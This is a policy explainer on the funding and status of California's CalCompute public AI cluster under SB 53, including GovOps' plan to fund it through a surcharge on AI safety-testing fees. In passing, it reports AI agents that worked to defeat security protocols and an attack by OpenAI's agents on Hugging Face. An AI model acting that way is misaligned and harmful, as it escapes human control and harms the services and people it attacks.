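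SB 53 still places some burden on startups. It sets no minimum training cost, so a startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report safety incidents even if the training was fairly cheap. More companies will reach that threshold as computing gets cheaper. But reporting an incident is far less work than complying with SB 1047, and a typical user of a public cluster would not come close to the threshold.

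The history of SB 53 is also a rough test of how much CalCompute mattered to opponents. In April 2025, when the bill contained only the CalCompute plan and whistleblower protections, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no opposition. The committee supported its case for the cluster by citing Li, who had told the Washington Post that the public sector was falling far behind industry in resources and talent. By mid-July, Wiener had added the rules for developers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress then opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Both versions included CalCompute, so the rules probably drew the opposition, and the promise of a cluster did not win these groups over.

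## Has CalCompute been funded or built?

As of early December 2026, California has not built any part of CalCompute, and the Legislature does not appear to have appropriated money even for the official plan. An independent group is writing a plan without state funding. In November, GovOps proposed a way to pay for the cluster that would require new legislation.

### What the plan and the cluster would cost

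GovOps estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis of SB 53. The money would have paid for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. GovOps could not give the committee a breakdown, and the committee's own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. GovOps had left out members' travel and other expenses, which might have added a few tens of thousands at most.

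With a smaller appropriation, GovOps would have had to find the rest elsewhere or produce a thinner report.

The committee had no estimate for the cluster itself. It warned that running CalCompute could cost the University of California an "unknown but potentially significant amount", which private donations might partly offset. A more precise estimate was hardly possible because nobody had decided how many chips the cluster would have or who would use them.

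Public projects elsewhere give a rough idea of what the cluster might cost. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the cluster, puts the cost of New York's Empire AI at $400 million and the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource at £300 million. At Empire AI's price, the cluster would cost 160 times as much as the plan. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $40 million, or 16 times as much as the plan.

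These totals are only a loose guide because they do not show how much computing researchers got for the money or what the machines cost to run each year. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so California would have to keep spending after it opened a cluster.

### What happened in the 2026 budget

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months into the state's fiscal year, so the first ordinary chance to fund the consortium was the 2026–27 budget. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, and the Legislature must pass it by mid-June.

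Newsom's budget did request money for SB 53, but for a different part of the law. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on April 23, lists a request from the Department of Technology. SB 53 requires that department to review the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model" every year and recommend updates. The same hearing covered three requests for GovOps, and none was for CalCompute:

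| Request for 2026–27 | Amount | Staff recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps: California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college faculty | $4 million | Decide later |
| GovOps: new Office of Civil Rights | $3.58 million | Decide later |
| GovOps: office for a new education council | Four positions | Approve |
| Department of Technology: SB 53 duties | One position, plus $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants | Approve |
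| GovOps: CalCompute consortium | No request listed | None |

The $2.5 million for CalCompute would have been less than the request for either the Learning Lab or the civil rights office, so the amount alone does not explain why it was missing. But money was tight, and the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, recommended rejecting the Learning Lab request, partly to reduce projected deficits in later years.

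SB 53's wording may also have made CalCompute easy to leave unfunded. The administration argued that the Department of Technology would miss a reporting deadline of January 1, 2027, without extra money. The CalCompute report has the same deadline, but GovOps has to meet it only if the Legislature funds the work. No agency would therefore have broken the law if the money for CalCompute was refused.

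Another committee may have considered CalCompute, since one hearing doesn't cover the whole budget. StateScoop reported that the state omitted the project from the budget "during a May review". That could mean Newsom withdrew an earlier proposal or declined to add one. The April agenda makes the second more likely, since it included GovOps' other requests.

The enacted budget very probably has no money for CalCompute either. The independent group formed because the state had left the project out of the budget, and GovOps was still looking for funding in November. There is no sign that the Legislature later funded the planning through a separate bill.

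### A consortium without an appropriation

State officials could not fill the 14 seats on the statutory consortium because there was no money. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition was inviting applications for its nomination to those seats and doing its own research on all seven subjects that SB 53 requires the framework to cover. The coalition's partners include Encode and the Economic Security Project, both tied to the sponsorship of the two bills.

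After the May budget decision, supporters stopped waiting for official appointments. Daniel Romo told StateScoop that "an independent community group" already working with GovOps decided it had the contacts to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said. The group appears to be the UC CalCompute Coalition, because the coalition and the new consortium share a website.

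Romo directs the resulting body, the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. It includes researchers from seven California universities, among them the University of Southern California and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Empire AI is also involved, which should help because its staff know how to set up a public computing project.

The independent consortium could easily be mistaken for the statutory one because their names are similar, but it chose its own members. State officials would appoint the statutory consortium, with seats set aside for labor and public interest groups. StateScoop's account of the independent group mentions universities and research organizations but no unions, although SB 53 requires the planners to consider the public workforce.

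The group also has ties to the bills' sponsors. People who have campaigned for a public cluster may know the subject well, but they are unlikely to conclude that California doesn't need one, so legislators would have good reason to ask for an independent check of any cost estimate in the group's report.

#### What its report will cover

Romo's group plans to publish its report by January 1, 2027. According to StateScoop, the report will describe which agencies, institutions, cities and communities have computing capacity, which still need it, and how they could share it. The group is also looking at which public benefit programs use those resources and which workforce programs could gain from better access to AI. Romo hopes to turn the survey into a map that the group keeps up to date.

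This work would cover much of the infrastructure survey and some of the workforce analysis that SB 53 requires. It is less clear how much progress the group has made on the cluster's cost, governance and contracts with companies. Legislators would need those parts most to decide whether to build it.

Sharing existing machines would not by itself create the "fully owned and hosted" platform described in SB 53, and there may be little to share because universities have so few advanced GPUs. But sharing could start sooner and cost less than building CalCompute, and it might help a small college that needs a few chips for a week.

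#### Whether it can meet the legal duty

The group's report cannot satisfy SB 53, which requires GovOps to submit a report from the statutory consortium, because that consortium has no members. GovOps could send the independent report to the Legislature, but approving the group does not make the group's members state appointees.

This makes little practical difference for now because the duty is not yet in force. The state's online register of required reports is misleading on this point. In August 2026 its entry, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed the January 1 due date but not the funding condition. The entry showed no report filed, and Romo's group was still preparing its own report on December 1. If the entry is still blank after January 1, GovOps will look late even though it has broken no law.

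The independent report could still save the state time and money. If legislators fund the statutory consortium in 2027, its members could start from the group's survey, though legislators will probably need to set a new deadline. The Legislature could also skip the consortium and pass a new law to build the cluster, using any parts of the report it finds convincing.

### GovOps' plan to fund it through safety testing

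The most specific funding idea so far came from GovOps in November 2026 and grew out of a wider effort to have outsiders check AI models. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that certification is due by 2028.

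Later that month, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It cites apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. According to the Governor of California, the order directed state agencies to speed up SB 813 and convened four outside experts to recommend further changes to the law.

GovOps consulted those experts for its November 16 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. GovOps proposed letting outside researchers test models on CalCompute and suggested funding the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to verification organizations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

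#### How much a surcharge could raise

Suppose a developer pays $1 million to have a model tested and the surcharge is 10%. The developer would pay another $100,000, which would go toward CalCompute. The 10% rate is only an example, but it shows how large the testing industry would have to be:

| Amount to raise | Testing fees needed at 10% |
|---|---|
| $2.5 million, GovOps' estimate for the plan | $25 million |
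| $40 million, a tenth of Empire AI's cost | $400 million |
| $400 million, Empire AI's full cost | $4 billion |

There is little public evidence on how large these fees will be. Stan reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens in one investigation. Tokens are the units of text that companies usually charge by when people use a model. If every test brought a fee of that size, a 10% surcharge would raise $40,000 per test, so it would take 63 tests to cover the planning and 1,000 to raise $40 million. Fees could be much higher, since the $400,000 covers only tokens, not the investigators' salaries.

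A surcharge could plausibly pay for the plan or for rented computing time. It could support a large cluster only if mandatory testing became a large market or the rate were very high. The state couldn't collect anything until developers started buying certified tests, so the surcharge could not pay for planning now unless legislators advanced the money.

#### What the Legislature would have to pass

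GovOps can recommend a surcharge, but only the Legislature can impose one. The Legislature would probably also have to make testing mandatory, as GovOps proposed, because voluntary testing would produce a small, unreliable income. It would also have to appropriate the proceeds. One bill could do all of this and activate the statutory consortium, but legislators would still need to authorize the cluster itself.

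The vote could be difficult because California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to approve a new state tax, and it counts most compulsory charges as taxes. It exempts charges that cover the reasonable cost of regulation. A surcharge might qualify for this exemption if it paid for a cluster that safety testers use, but probably not if it paid for general university research. Supporters may therefore have a legal reason to present CalCompute mainly as a tool for oversight.

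A surcharge on testing would also give developers a reason to choose cheaper tests, though they could not avoid mandatory ones. A charge based on a developer's revenue or computing use would avoid this problem.

On the other hand, a surcharge would protect the cluster's independence better than the private donations that worried the Future of Life Institute, because a company cannot withdraw a compulsory payment when it dislikes a test result.

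Testers' independence from AI companies is a concern. OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. A public cluster could make testers less reliant on developers for computing, but they would still depend on developers for access to closed models.

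#### From helping startups to checking developers

In 2024 and 2025, supporters presented CalCompute largely as a way for startups and researchers to build AI. GovOps now proposes that its main purpose be to let independent researchers check what developers have built. This is partly a return to SB 1047's original text, which put safety research ahead of wider access.

Startups have lost the most from this change. GovOps' case for the cluster concerns independent researchers, and Romo's group is looking at universities, nonprofits and community organizations. Newsom's summary of the recommendations calls for baseline standards and independent testing for AI companies in general. Unless lawmakers exempt small developers, startups could owe a surcharge for a cluster they have no right to use, even though supporters once cited CalCompute as proof that AI regulation would help them.

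CalCompute is also a small part of the November package. Newsom left it out of his list of the main recommendations and gave more attention to emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors. During the campaign, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute, Lost Coast Outpost reported. But when he responded to GovOps' recommendations, he promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7.

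### The universities' own plans

California's public colleges are exploring their own AI infrastructure rather than waiting for CalCompute. The California Community Colleges, the largest higher education system in the country, want $21 million from the state next year for an AI network that relies less on commercial providers, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The request is more than eight times GovOps' estimate for planning CalCompute. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and California State University says it is having "initial conversations" with the other two systems.

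Through these projects, the colleges mainly want to give students and staff alternatives to commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whereas CalCompute's supporters mostly had research and development in mind. Running a chatbot for thousands of students means answering many small requests, while training a model can occupy hundreds of connected chips for weeks. One data center could do both, but its designers would have to plan for both uses.

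The community colleges also have a simpler financial case than CalCompute, because they can compare the cost of their network with what they would otherwise pay for commercial products. They say the network would cost a "fraction" as much. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month for ChatGPT. At that rate, $21 million would buy a year's access for 175,000 people. CalCompute has no comparable spending to replace, because many of its intended users cannot afford much computing now.

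Meanwhile, California is still buying commercial AI. The University of California announced a new ChatGPT deal with OpenAI in November, before they had settled the purchasing terms. StateScoop reported that in June, Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price.

The colleges' plans could help CalCompute or compete with it. SB 53 makes the University of California the preferred host, and a university that already runs an AI data center would have trained staff, power and cooling. But legislators who have just paid for a college network may be reluctant to fund a second public system, especially if they do not see how the two differ.
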